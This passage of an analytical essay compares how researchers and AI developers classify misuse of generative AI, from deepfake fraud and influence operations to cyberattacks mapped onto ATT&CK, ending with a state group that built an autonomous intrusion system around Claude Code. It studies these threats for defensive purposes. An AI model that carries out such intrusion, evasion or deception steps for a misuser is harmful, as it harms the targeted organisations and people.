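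This can change which goal comes first. Suppose a researcher has ten cases. Four are political campaigns that each use fake accounts, false pictures and automated posting, and six are frauds that each use a single cloned voice.

| Goal | Cases | Share of cases | Tactics per case | Tags | Share of tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political influence | 4 | 40% | 3 | 12 | 67% |
| Fraud | 6 | 60% | 1 | 6 | 33% |

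Fraud is the more common goal, but political influence has twice as many tags.

In the real collection, the average case has about 1.3 tags. If the political cases matched that average and every profit case had only one tag, there would be about 51 cases of each. Such a tie seems unlikely, because content farms usually combine mass production with falsification or copying, which gives them at least two tags. Opinion manipulation was probably the most common goal, but nobody can calculate its true share from the published tables. They show only that it was the main goal in at least 20 cases, since impersonation for that purpose has 20 tags, and in at most 66, or 10% to 35% of the collection.

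Other results still hold after the correction. A case should have any one tactic only once, so the 55 impersonation tags represent 55 cases, which is 29% of cases but only 22% of tags. The statement that nearly nine in ten cases exploited ordinary capabilities is also based on tags (219 out of 249). But the other 30 tags, for attacks on systems, can come from at most 30 cases, so at least 161 of the 191 cases, or 84%, involved no such attack.

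The study's table of media has a third total, 258, because one tactic can involve several media. Sockpuppeting has 31 tags in the table of goals but 48 links to media, probably because a fake profile often needs both a picture and text. Impersonation has 28 links to audio and 21 to video.

Iyer (2024), in *Researchers Develop Taxonomy of Generative AI Misuse From Real World Data*, repeats the mistaken wording, describing the 27%, 21% and 18% as shares of "all reported cases". Rowe and colleagues label the counts in their Reddit study more clearly, as "post allocations".

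### Harmful uses that broke no rules

According to Marchal and colleagues, some newer uses of generative AI are often not openly malicious and don't explicitly break the tools' terms, yet could still do considerable harm. The news site 404 Media led its article about the study with this finding, which applies to flattering political images, mass-produced junk and the synthetic voices of the dead. *Mapping the misuse of generative AI* (Marchal and Xu, 2024) adds the example of government officials who suddenly address voters in several languages without disclosing their use of AI.

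The main harm here is a loss of trust, which politicians can exploit. Marchal and colleagues cite an Indian politician who dismissed scandalous audio clips as deepfakes. Convincing fakes make it easier to deny real evidence, an effect researchers call the "liar's dividend".

The study does not report how many of its 191 cases complied with the rules. Finding out would require identifying the tool in each case and reading the terms in force at the time, and many news reports don't name the tool. The list of goals can't show which cases complied either. The study classes opinion manipulation, profit, reach, subversion and parody as not inherently adversarial, and these goals account for 132 of the 249 tags. But 13 of the profit tags are for sexual images of adults or children, which developers generally prohibit.

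Developers also face a conflict, because they are trying to improve some of the abilities that misusers want, such as photorealism. Marchal and colleagues see some promise in watermarks and tools that detect synthetic media, but expect misusers to find ways around them. Where the risk is high and other measures fail, they suggest restricting what a model can do. For deception that depends on people's ordinary trust in each other, they recommend "prebunking", or teaching people about manipulative techniques before they encounter them. This would help a family recognise a fake emergency call, but it would not help a woman whose picture someone has already put through a nudify app.

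### Limits and later revisions

Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the press favours sensational stories and misuse that people can see or hear. A criminal who uses AI to disguise malicious code may never appear in the news, and a company that notices may not disclose it. They would like a confidential reporting system similar to one used in aviation. They also describe their results as a snapshot from a time when most of the tools in their cases still worked from text prompts.

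Marchal and Xu add that the study did not compare AI with older methods such as ordinary image editing. Anecdotal evidence at the time suggested that these were still more common. The study therefore cannot show how much AI added to fraud or propaganda, even within the cases it collected.

Its political categories have a further weakness, because they do not separate deception from open exaggeration. *Generative Propaganda*, which draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India, offers a way to do this with a grid for portrayals of candidates:

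| | Obvious use of AI | Hidden use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Promotional | "Soft fake": a candidate's cloned voice sings | "Auth fake": an authorised speech dubbed into other languages |
| Derogatory | "Deep roast": a satirical face swap | "Deep fake": a speech altered to include controversial remarks |

Under the 2024 taxonomy, the singing candidate and the altered speech could both count as impersonation. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, partly to avoid legal trouble. One consultant made a candidate's image look like a cartoon, and his audience understood the message without believing the picture was real. The grid in *Generative Propaganda* would improve the coding of political cases, as long as the coder can tell what viewers would have noticed, though the paper is not presented as a revision of the earlier study.

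*The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) questions the emphasis on political video. It finds that the synthetic media that plausibly affected politics was audio, and it reports rapid growth in fraud using cloned voices and synthetic identities. The finding about audio is compatible with the 2024 results, in which impersonation used audio more often than video. But readers who remember only that opinion manipulation ranked first in those results could easily prepare for political video and overlook cloned voices.

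Later taxonomies don't always keep the two branches apart. Huwyler puts deepfakes, disinformation, prompt injection and jailbreaking in a single "Misuse" domain. This may suit a company that wants one list of threats, but it hides the 2024 study's best-supported finding, that most reported misusers didn't need to attack a system.

The 2024 categories are also too coarse for cybercrime, which has only three tags. Help with writing malicious software has no tactic of its own, so it falls under scaling and targeting, the same labels that cover bulk phishing emails. Newer evidence suggests that specialised schemes also have gaps. Anthropic matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity to an established framework for cyberattacks, but found that the framework had no categories for the behaviour that distinguished the most dangerous actors.

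New categories would fill such gaps, but each revision makes it harder to compare new cases with old ones, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. Someone who added a tactic for malicious software now would have to recode the 191 reports before drawing any trend from the old and new cases together.

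## What changes when cases are sorted by harm, cause or victim?

A list of tactics helps someone trying to prevent a particular misuse of an AI tool, but an insurer or a victims' charity would rather know what harm resulted and who suffered it. In 2025, Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University recorded the harm, victims and cause for each of 499 generative AI incidents from AIID and the AIAAIC repository. They left out the OECD's monitor because it uses software to select its entries and defines an incident more broadly.

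### How two people coded 499 incidents

Both databases cover AI of every kind, so the team selected by hand the cases where a generative system was at fault. For each case they recorded the type of output (text, image, audio, video or a mixture), up to two groups who were harmed, up to two types of harm, and every failure mode that contributed. They took their first failure modes from a list of engineering failures. Few of these applied when the software worked and a person abused it, so they added failure modes for human conduct.

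Two authors trained together on a random tenth of the cases, coded the rest separately, and met occasionally to settle every disagreement. They don't report how often they disagreed, but they published their codebooks and the coded incidents, so readers can check any label.

The final list has 41 harms in 12 categories. The coders assigned 802 harm tags, about 1.6 per incident.

| Category of harm | Tags | Largest harm within it |
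|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 178 | Impersonation or identity theft (108) |
| Political and economic | 106 | Political manipulation or interference (95) |
| Misinformation | 84 | Spreading false beliefs (68) |
| Societal and cultural | 80 | Overburdening ecosystems (26) |
| Reputational | 80 | Loss of confidence or trust (58) |
| Representation and toxicity | 71 | Toxic content (48) |
| Psychological | 69 | Sexualisation (46) |
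| Financial and business | 62 | Lost money or earnings (52) |
| Four smaller categories | 72 | |

The name of the largest of the 12 categories, "Autonomy", is misleading because it suggests people losing control over their own decisions. The category consists mostly of deepfakes and copyright disputes. Only one of its 178 tags is for a loss of autonomy or agency, and the others are for impersonation or for lost rights over creative work or one's own likeness.

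The 14 failure modes fall into four groups, according to whether the problem arose in the design, development, release or use of the system. Problems of use appear in 301 incidents, or 60%. Malicious use is the most common failure mode, with 198 incidents, followed by problems with how developers collected and used data (86), undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI (80) and hallucination (56). Each incident counts at most once toward each failure mode, so 40% of the incidents involved malicious use. The percentages Marchal and colleagues gave for misusers' goals can't be read as shares of incidents in this way.

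An incident can have several failure modes, and the combinations are sometimes more useful than the totals. When invented citations reached a court, the coders usually recorded both hallucination and "improper use", because the model made up the cases and the lawyer failed to check them. Avoiding either failure could have prevented the harm. A Canadian lawyer who cited invented cases in a divorce said she had not realised that ChatGPT could hallucinate, and Li and colleagues recommend teaching the public such basics. That might well have helped her, but it would do nothing about the 198 incidents in which the user meant harm.

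In their preprint, Li and colleagues wrote that use-related issues had "caused" most of the incidents. In the published version, they changed this to "associated with" and called the analysis strictly correlative. The later wording is right, since it is rarely possible to tell from news reports what would have happened without the AI.

### When nobody knows the outcome

News reports often don't show whether harm occurred. When a report didn't, Li and colleagues coded the worst plausible outcome. In one of the 499 cases, a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and nobody established whether the advice was wrong. The coders treated the dog's death as a mistake that had caused the owner significant harm.

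The rule avoids a large and useless "unknown" category, but it changes the meaning of the totals. The 802 tags mix harm that happened with harm that might have happened, and the coding scheme does not distinguish between them. The effect is probably largest in politics, because a reporter can show that a fake video of a candidate circulated but can rarely show that it changed a vote. The 95 tags for political manipulation are therefore best read as a count of attempts.

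The counts by failure mode depend less on the rule. The figure of 198 hardly depends on it, because a person who clones a voice to deceive someone has used AI maliciously whether or not the victim pays.

The limit of two harms per case also affects the results. When a case had more, the coders kept the two most severe, judging by how many people were affected and how bad the harm could be. The fake kidnapping call in Martinez would probably count as impersonation and financial loss, so the five hours of terror it caused would not be recorded. The whole collection has only five tags for emotional distress, but given the limit, this doesn't show that deepfakes and fraud seldom distress people.

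### Victims who never used the system

Li and colleagues divide those harmed into people who deliberately interacted with the AI system and people who did not. The first group includes developers and both individual and organisational users. The second includes everyone else, such as the woman in a fake pornographic video, the editors of several magazines who received so many poor AI-written stories that they closed their online submission pages, and society as a whole.

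Most of the harm affected people who had not used the system. All but one case of autonomy harm affected third parties, and all but one case of political and economic harm affected society. Only reputational harms tended to affect users or developers. When users were harmed, the most common failure mode was hallucination.

Li and colleagues conclude from this that developers have little reason to test for harm to people other than their users. People who choose to use a risky product normally carry some of the risk themselves, which gives them a reason to be careful. With generative AI, the user often gets the benefit while a stranger is harmed, and the stranger has no contract with the developer and may have to sue. Li and colleagues therefore think that outside bodies must reward or require testing for harm to outsiders. They add that tests of a model's own abilities would mostly protect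 its users.

The argument is convincing for misuse, because fraudsters set out to defraud other people, but it is weaker for generative AI in general. Li and colleagues say that some slow harms, such as addiction, isolation and a decline in critical thinking, may fall mainly on users and would rarely appear in an incident database. In the Reddit posts that Rowe and colleagues collected, more than 70% of the complaints concerned harm to the person posting.

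### Why an earlier study found the opposite

In 2024 Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues used language models to classify 639 incidents by the type of harm, where it originated and who suffered it. According to Li and colleagues, the vast majority of these incidents harmed the person directly interacting with the AI, and most of the harm was not malicious. A year later, the Carnegie Mellon team found the opposite about who was harmed. Their findings on malice differed less sharply, because malicious use was the most common failure mode in their collection but appeared in only 40% of the incidents.

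Li and colleagues attribute both differences to the kinds of AI involved. The 639 incidents covered all AI, including older systems that steer vehicles or sort applicants. A car with driver assistance that brakes for no reason on a motorway endangers its own user, though nobody intended harm. When someone makes a deepfake, the user is the offender and the victim is somebody else. The two differences are therefore closely related, because a collection with more malicious users will nearly always have more victims who are not users. Li and colleagues also cite *Not My Voice!*, which found that most harm from speech generators fell on people who had not interacted with them.

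This explanation is probably right, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because the studies differed in other ways too. One used language models as coders and the other used people. They also grouped victims differently. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails* describes the 2024 scheme as dividing them into users, subjects, institutions and the public. Li and colleagues count someone as interacting with a system only if they do so directly and on purpose, so a person who unknowingly talks to a cloned voice is a third party. A coder with a looser definition could call the same person a direct user. A proper test would apply one codebook to both generative and older systems.

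The nearest thing to such a test is the AI Incident Tracker, run by the MIT AI Risk Repository, which classifies every incident in AIID with the same language model pipeline. Its labels show that the share of deliberate incidents has risen each year. Video, voice and image generators have gone from a small part of the database to about half of reported incidents since 2022. This supports Li and colleagues and suggests that a new study of all AI would no longer get the 2024 result.

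The difference may have more to do with fake media than with generative AI as such. Among the 499 incidents, malicious use was the most common failure mode for images, audio, video and mixed output, but not for text. Hallucination was prevalent in the text incidents, which formed the largest group, at 219. A hallucination, such as a chatbot inventing a court case, is more like a failure of an unreliable older system than a voice-cloning scam.

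### Who caused it, and did they mean to?

The MIT scheme began as a way to organise risks described in documents. It combines 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, and researchers later applied it to incidents. A coder, human or machine, answers four questions:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Who or what was the main cause? | Human, AI, other |
| Was the outcome intended? | Intentional, unintentional, other |
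| When did it occur? | Before deployment, after deployment, other |
| What kind of risk was it? | One of seven domains, split into more than 20 subdomains |

The AI Incident Database shows automatically generated labels for 988 of its incidents, and 283 of these are in the fourth domain, "Malicious actors & misuse". Of those 283, 193 concern fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, 84 concern disinformation, surveillance and influence, and six concern cyberattacks and weapons.

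The count of 283 leaves out many misuse cases. The same labels mark 416 incidents as intentional, so at least 133 intentional incidents must be in other domains. The definitions place some kinds of misuse in those domains. Attacks on AI systems belong under privacy and security. Sexual imagery made to humiliate someone belongs under fraud and manipulation, but child sexual abuse material is listed as an example of toxic content, which is in a different domain. Some of the 133 may not be misuse, since a company can intend an outcome that others consider harmful.

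The labels list AI as the main cause of 699 incidents and a human as the main cause of only 281. Even if every human-caused incident was intentional, at least 127 intentional incidents must have AI as their main cause. The definition of an AI cause includes "generating harmful content", so when a person uses a deepfake to defraud someone, a coder can reasonably choose either the AI or the person as the main cause. A search for incidents that humans caused on purpose would therefore miss many that belong there.

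The question about timing has the opposite fault, because nearly every incident gets the same answer, with 958 of the 988 labelled as occurring after deployment. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails* criticises the MIT scheme as too coarse on this point and uses four stages instead. Of its 202 privacy and ethics incidents, it places 14% in training, 31% in deployment, 61% in application and 5% in communication with users, with some incidents in more than one stage. It also separates human causes from those that lie with developers, organisations and governments.

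The causes researchers record, even detailed ones, depend on what they set out to look for. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI had failed at work because it had the wrong character for the job, such as being imaginative when a lawyer needed it to be practical. Their scheme attributes invented citations mostly to overly imaginative AI, whereas Li and colleagues would record the causes as hallucination and the lawyer's carelessness.

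De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues conclude that such mismatches caused 84% of 214 workplace incidents, and that 74% of the mismatched tasks could be attributed to developers. They based the second figure on a survey of 197 developers, who had not necessarily built any of the systems that failed. The survey asked what character an AI system should have for each task, and they blamed developers when the answers differed from what workers wanted.

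### Harm that someone can observe

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, designed a harm taxonomy that AIID hosts alongside the MIT labels. The coder first decides whether the harm was tangible, meaning an observable injury, loss or damage. Intangible harm, such as a violation of rights, usually can't be observed directly and often depends on social norms. The coder then separates harm that happened from near misses and issues that could cause harm later, and records details such as the sector, place and date. Paeth and colleagues report that 214 incidents had these classifications when they wrote.

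This approach avoids the main weakness of the worst-case rule. The attempted fraud on DNB Bank would be classed as a near miss, not as a loss of several million dollars. The approach works less well for intangible harm because, as Paeth and colleagues say, it is inherently difficult to know whether such harm definitely occurred or only could have. A coder classifying a fake video of a candidate faces the same difficulty as Li and colleagues did, but has no rule to settle it.

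An earlier version of the CSET taxonomy also rated severity. According to the AI Incident Database, two CSET annotators independently classified each incident, colleagues reviewed their work, and a random selection was checked again. The annotators judged the harm negligible in 46 incidents and severe in six. This process takes a lot of labor, which may be one reason human coders have covered only a fraction of the database.

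AIID also hosts the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which experts had applied to 188 incidents by the time of the same paper. It records what an AI system was for, how it worked and which technical fault led to the harm. Coders mark each answer as known or potential and keep the supporting passage from the report. As Paeth and colleagues acknowledge, the taxonomy fits misuse badly, because a deepfake program that produces a convincing fake has no technical fault to record.

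### One fraud under every scheme

In the fraud against Arup, a finance worker paid out about $25 million after a video call with a fake finance chief and other fake colleagues. How the case is classified depends heavily on the scheme. The table applies each scheme's published definitions to it, though official coders might decide some points differently.

| Scheme | What a coder would record | What the record leaves out |
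|---|---|---|
| Marchal and colleagues | Impersonation, for the purpose of fraud | Who suffered, and how much they lost |
| Li and colleagues | Video; an organisation and individuals other than the user; impersonation and financial loss; malicious use | The size of the loss; any third victim or harm |
| MIT | Human, intentional, after deployment; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | The victim; the use of a video call |
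| CSET | Tangible financial harm that happened; sector, place and date | The misuser's tactic |
| Goals, Methods, and Failures | The purpose and method of the deepfake software | The cause, since nothing failed technically |

The victims in the Arup case are hard to code. Arup lost the money, the executives had their faces and voices imitated, and the worker had to live with having made the payment. Li and colleagues allow two groups of victims, and their coders would probably choose the company and "individuals beyond the end user". The second label covers both the executives and the worker, despite their very different experiences. *Not My Voice!* would separate them, because it distinguishes being the subject of a synthetic voice from being harmed by one. It also classifies the intentions of those responsible separately, and distinguishes those who created the AI system from those who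 only deployed it.

Classifications also differ on who counts as a "deployer". The AI Incident Database (AIID) includes anyone who intentionally used the system in a real setting, according to its *Editorial and Research Guide*, so the fraudsters in the Arup case are deployers. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) follows European law instead, and its coders look for the organisation that provided or deployed the system. In one of the paper's examples, hackers exploited an AI system at Meta. AIID lists them as deployers alongside Meta, but the paper's codebook does not. Its coders might well find no deployer in the Arup case.

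None of the fields in the table covers how Arup approved large payments, which a company trying to avoid a similar fraud would probably ask about first. All these schemes were designed to explain what AI did, but the best defence against a fake colleague may be to confirm the request with a second phone call.

The breadth of the categories also affects the results. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had warned investors about a kind of AI harm before or after it occurred. They found no such warning for 50% of the incidents when they used 24 types of risk, 42% when they used the seven broad MIT domains, and 26% when they counted any mention of AI harm. The companies and incidents were the same each time, but broader categories make it easier to find a match. A percentage of this kind therefore means little unless the reader knows how finely the researchers divided the cases.

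### How far do two coders agree?

A good scheme is of little use if two people apply it differently. To see how Cohen's kappa allows for chance, suppose two coders read the same 100 incidents and decide whether each one involved malicious use:

| | Second coder: malicious | Second coder: not malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: malicious | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| First coder: not malicious | 8 | 52 | 60 |
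| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 32 + 52 = 84 of the 100 incidents. If each had applied the label "malicious" to 40 incidents at random, both would choose "malicious" in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of cases and "not malicious" in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so they would agree 52% of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.67, which researchers usually call substantial agreement.

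Percentage agreement can make the coding of a rare category look much more reliable than it is. Suppose the coders now look for attacks on AI systems, and each finds five among the 100 incidents, but only two of these are the same. They disagree about six of the eight incidents that at least one of them labelled an attack. Their overall agreement is still 94%, because they agree that the other 92 incidents involved no attack. Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is only 0.37.

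High agreement also doesn't make the labels true. Two coders who both imagine the worst outcome will agree more often than two who each try to guess what happened, but their labels won't be any more accurate. The CSET team improved its definitions and examples several times. Paeth and colleagues report that this reduced the variation between annotators but didn't end it, partly because annotators bring different cultural and personal experiences to the work.

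### Language models as coders

Two people can code 499 incidents but not the thousands now in the databases. Allmendinger and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to classify 9,001 incidents from AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. The model had to supply a quotation and an explanation for each label, which makes its mistakes easier to find. The team first screened uncertain reports from the OECD's monitor for whether harm had occurred, rather than assuming the worst as Li and colleagues did.

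On a sample of 100 incidents, the model's labels agreed with those of a human coder with a kappa of 0.92. The team also had a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, code a tenth of the incidents and compared the two models over three runs:

| Label | Kappa between the two models |
|---|---|
| Type of risk | 0.88–0.90 |
| Who suffered the harm | 0.76–0.83 |
| Where the harm arose (the system, its use or its wider effects) | 0.73–0.80 |
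| Provider | 0.86–0.92 |
| Deployer | 0.66–0.84 |

The models did well on the type of risk and less well on victims and deployers, terms that human researchers also define differently. These figures may slightly overstate how well the models did. Both models come from the same company and could make the same mistakes, and the comparison with a human used only one person.

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues took more care with the human labels. Two researchers first decided independently which of 100 incidents had happened at work, and their answers agreed with a kappa of 0.79. They then settled on a shared set of answers, against which GPT-5 scored 0.66. After the researchers studied its mistakes and rewrote the instructions, the score rose to 0.85. This suggests that a model can match careful people on a fairly simple question. But the researchers retested the model on the same 100 incidents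 they had used to improve the instructions, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

In later steps, De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues showed the human coders the model's labels and asked whether they agreed. The scores reached 0.90 and 0.97, but this test is easier to pass because people are more likely to accept a plausible answer they are shown than to arrive at it alone.

The MIT AI Risk Repository has published less about the accuracy of its tracker. It says that its pipeline agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other, and promises an article with the details. The claim is hard to judge without knowing how often the experts agree, because matching experts who often disagree is a low standard. TIME also described the approach as not yet fully validated. The Repository warns that some labels will be wrong and that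 the tracker's trends are only indicative. The tracker now labels about half of all incidents as intentional, compared with 42% among the 988 labels displayed by AIID. Newer incidents or changes to the pipeline could explain the difference.

Even a fairly accurate model can badly distort the count for a rare category. If 20 of 1,000 incidents are cyberattacks, and a model finds 90% of them but also wrongly labels 2% of the others as cyberattacks, it will count 18 real cyberattacks and about 20 false ones. That total of 38 is nearly double the true number. With the same error rates, a category with 400 real cases would get 360 correct labels and 12 wrong ones, for a total of 372. The tracker's finding that fraud is common is therefore much more reliable than any trend in its smallest categories.

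Language models mainly help catalogues that keep changing their categories by recoding old cases with little effort. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, its current method, which uses language models to classify events, dates from November 2024. The OECD is also applying it to older entries, so that a change in coding isn't mistaken for a change in the events themselves.

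## What do developers' own records of misuse add?

News reports, court papers and Reddit posts depend on somebody noticing that something went wrong. The companies that run AI models can sometimes see misuse earlier, while a fraudster is still inventing profiles or a propagandist is still drafting posts, because the work passes through their computers. They also see the attempts that failed and the requests their models refused. They publish a small part of this in threat reports, which describe misuse they found and stopped on their own services.

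### From a suspicious account to a published case

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes, among its simpler cases, a person who used the company's model, Claude, to write posts about Kenyan politics in batches of exactly 50. The person asked for posts that looked like spontaneous remarks by ordinary people. OpenAI had noticed a repeat offender on its own service and tipped off Anthropic. Anthropic's investigators then found the account, closed it and set up automatic detection for similar behaviour. They concluded that the posts had reached no real audience, but never learned who was behind them.

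Other cases start when a classifier flags or blocks a request, or when investigators look for a particular kind of abuse. A single request seldom shows whether someone is misusing the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text, changing code or creating a website, that could be innocent or not depending on who is asking. OpenAI therefore looks for patterns in an account's activity over time.

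The operators of a network of more than 20 dating apps advertised the service as fully human, but in two weeks Claude posed as over 4,700 people and chatted with at least 25,000 users. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, so the deception was visible only to someone who could see the whole business.

Investigators next look for linked accounts. Anthropic connected about 70 seemingly independent news sites to one account and a French advertising agency because the sites shared hosting. When investigators say who was responsible, they often say how confident they are. They had "high confidence" that officials of the United Arab Emirates were behind one influence operation, but only "low confidence" that a contractor for Chinese state security had tried to recruit informants in Syria. These ratings are judgements by people who have seen the evidence, and they don't correspond to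 any published probability.

The company then bans the accounts, uses what it learned to improve its detection, and often passes technical traces to other developers and the authorities. The public report may follow months later. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity it stopped as far back as December 2025.

A ban doesn't always end the misuse. The operator of one banned platform, which gave life scientists covert access to Claude, returned within days. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a mass surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The finished system runs on local models, so closing the consultant's account didn't affect it. When a developer says it "disrupted" an operation, it usually means it closed the accounts it could find.

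### How three companies divide up misuse

Anthropic sorts its cases into seven areas of harm: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, conventional weapons, dangerous biology and distillation. Distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, is a normal technique, but Anthropic objects to competitors who covertly distill its models on a huge scale. Marchal and colleagues would classify this as model extraction, a type of attack on an AI system. The other six areas mostly concern what people do with a working system.

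The area for influence operations has nine cases and the area for scams has only one, the dating apps, although fraud is one of the largest categories in the news-based databases. There is no area for sexual images. A developer's record reflects what its product is good for, and Claude mainly produces text and code, so a person who wants a cloned voice or a fake nude picture will usually go elsewhere.

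Whether the five cases in the biological area count as misuse also depends on the definition. They involve working scientists whose research could lead to medicines or vaccines as well as weapons, and Anthropic says it is not asserting that they intended harm. It banned some of them for using Claude from countries where it offers no service. Marchal and colleagues' definition requires only that harm may follow, so these cases could qualify as misuse. A catalogue of proven harmful use would have to leave them out or mark them as suspicions.

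OpenAI's October 2025 report sorted misuse into four groups: cyber operations, scams, covert influence operations, and abuses linked to authoritarian governments. Only the last group is defined by who committed the misuse rather than by what they did. A Chinese official's plan to monitor social media therefore belongs under authoritarian abuse in OpenAI's classification and under surveillance in Anthropic's. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, covers only two campaigns, both influence operations.

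OpenAI's format for describing single cases is more useful than the groups it sorts them into. In 2025 the format covered the actor, the behaviour, the "completions" (what the model produced) and the impact. Separating behaviour from completions helps a reader distinguish what someone asked for from what they got.

The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) makes a simpler division into AI as a tool and AI as a target, close to the two branches of the taxonomy by Marchal and colleagues. Google also has a source that the other two lack in its subsidiary Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for client organisations. This lets Google report on attacks that didn't involve its own model, Gemini.

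| | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI, June 2026 | Google, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main division | Seven areas of harm | Two influence campaigns | AI as a tool; AI as a target |
| Main evidence | Activity on Claude, tips, public research | Activity on ChatGPT, public social media posts | Activity on Gemini, investigations of break-ins, other research |
| Measure of effect | Reach, for influence operations; speed, scale and depth, for cyber operations | Reach | Description only |

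Anthropic and OpenAI both measure reach with the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to Category Six. OpenAI placed the June campaigns in Category One, as Anthropic did with the Kenyan posts. The 70 news sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages but reached only Category Two. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four, largely because a radio station broadcast its material every day. The amount of text that an AI produces is evidently a poor predictor of how many people will see it.

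The companies' totals can't be meaningfully added together, because the companies count different things and may be reporting on some of the same people. By October 2025 OpenAI had reported on over 40 networks, while Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude to a single distillation campaign. OpenAI also linked one influence operation that Anthropic had exposed to an actor whose accounts OpenAI had banned the year before.

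### What 832 banned accounts did

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) tried to give a broader picture of attackers who used Claude than case studies can. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more such accounts, but the study includes only those whose activity the company knew in enough detail to classify.

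The team extracted individual actions from a summary of what each account did and matched them to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods. In ATT&CK, a "tactic" is the purpose of a step in an attack, such as avoiding detection, and a "technique" is a way of achieving it. The accounts covered all 14 tactics, along with 482 techniques and sub-techniques, with 13,873 observations in total.

That comes to just under 17 observations per account, and the median account used 16 different techniques. An observation therefore probably means that an account used a technique at least once, so an attacker who wrote one malicious program may count the same as one who wrote fifty.

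| What the account used AI for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing malicious software | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Moving between computers inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of these people used AI to prepare an attack, and far fewer used it to find their way around a network they had already entered. The 54 accounts in the last row also had a higher average risk score, 56.4 on the company's scale from 0 to 100, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

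Several things security teams normally look at were poor guides to risk. The number of techniques an account used was only weakly related to its risk score, with a correlation of 0.27, where 1 is a perfect match. Skill made little difference to how many techniques attackers used. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. Four-fifths of the accounts misused Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs, but those that used the ordinary chat window had similar risk scores.

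The best-known result is that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Over the same period, the use of AI to look for user accounts inside a compromised system rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers, including those with little skill, are using AI further into their operations.

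The change in techniques supports this, but the risk figures call for more caution. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Most accounts in the first half of the year were rated low risk and most in the second half medium, so the rise doesn't mean that over half of the later accounts were highly dangerous. Guru and colleagues also say that more attackers are using AI, but a percentage of selected accounts can't show that. The share would have risen just as much if the second half of the sample had simply contained fewer low-risk accounts.

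### A score that adds where others multiply

The risk rating comes from the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES, which Anthropic developed for the purpose. It combines the threat posed by the person, the model's contribution to the harm they wanted, and the actual or possible impact. Security specialists traditionally use a different formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

Multiplication makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks any one ingredient will fail. But a single zero also reduces the whole score to zero. Guru and colleagues wanted to know which cases deserve attention, and they describe two that multiplication would hide. A beginner experimenting with a coding tool might produce a working attack program by accident, with no harmful intent. A criminal might finish some malicious software without leaving any sign of a victim.

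The table gives invented scores for two such cases. Each component runs from 0 to 10 and counts equally, and the last two columns show the results out of 100.

| Invented case | Threat | Model's contribution | Impact | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner with an accidental attack program | 0 | 9 | 6 | 50 | 0 |
| Criminal with finished software and no known victim | 9 | 9 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

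For the beginner, adding the scores gives 15 points out of a possible 30, or 50%, while multiplying them gives 0 × 9 × 6 = 0. A team that relied on multiplication would look at neither the beginner nor the criminal, although the criminal may only be waiting for a target.

Adding the components together can also hide differences between cases. An attacker who scored five on all three would get 50, the same as the beginner, despite having some hostile intent and having done some damage. Anyone who uses the total therefore also needs the three component scores. The beginner's accident would also fall outside most definitions of misuse, so ARiES is better suited to deciding what to investigate than to counting misuse. Guru and colleagues say the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

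### The attacker the catalogue could not describe

One attacker, a state-sponsored espionage group, received the maximum score of 100. The group had broken into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, and Anthropic made its campaign public in November 2025. Its range of ATT&CK techniques looked fairly ordinary. It used 30, nearly twice the median, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used a similar number and several low-risk accounts used more.

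The group stood out for how it combined these techniques. It had built a system around Claude Code that scouted targets, broke in, moved through networks and stole data, with people stepping in at only a few important moments. ATT&CK has a category for each of those steps, but none for an AI system that carries them out in sequence and chooses what to do next.

All 13,873 observations fitted ATT&CK, but this is limited evidence that ATT&CK is complete, because the team had searched the summaries for the kinds of action it describes and was unlikely to record anything else. Marchal and colleagues avoided this problem by changing their categories as they read their cases. Even a taxonomy that covers every recorded action can miss the feature that matters most, and asking what the worst cases have in common is a good way to check for this.

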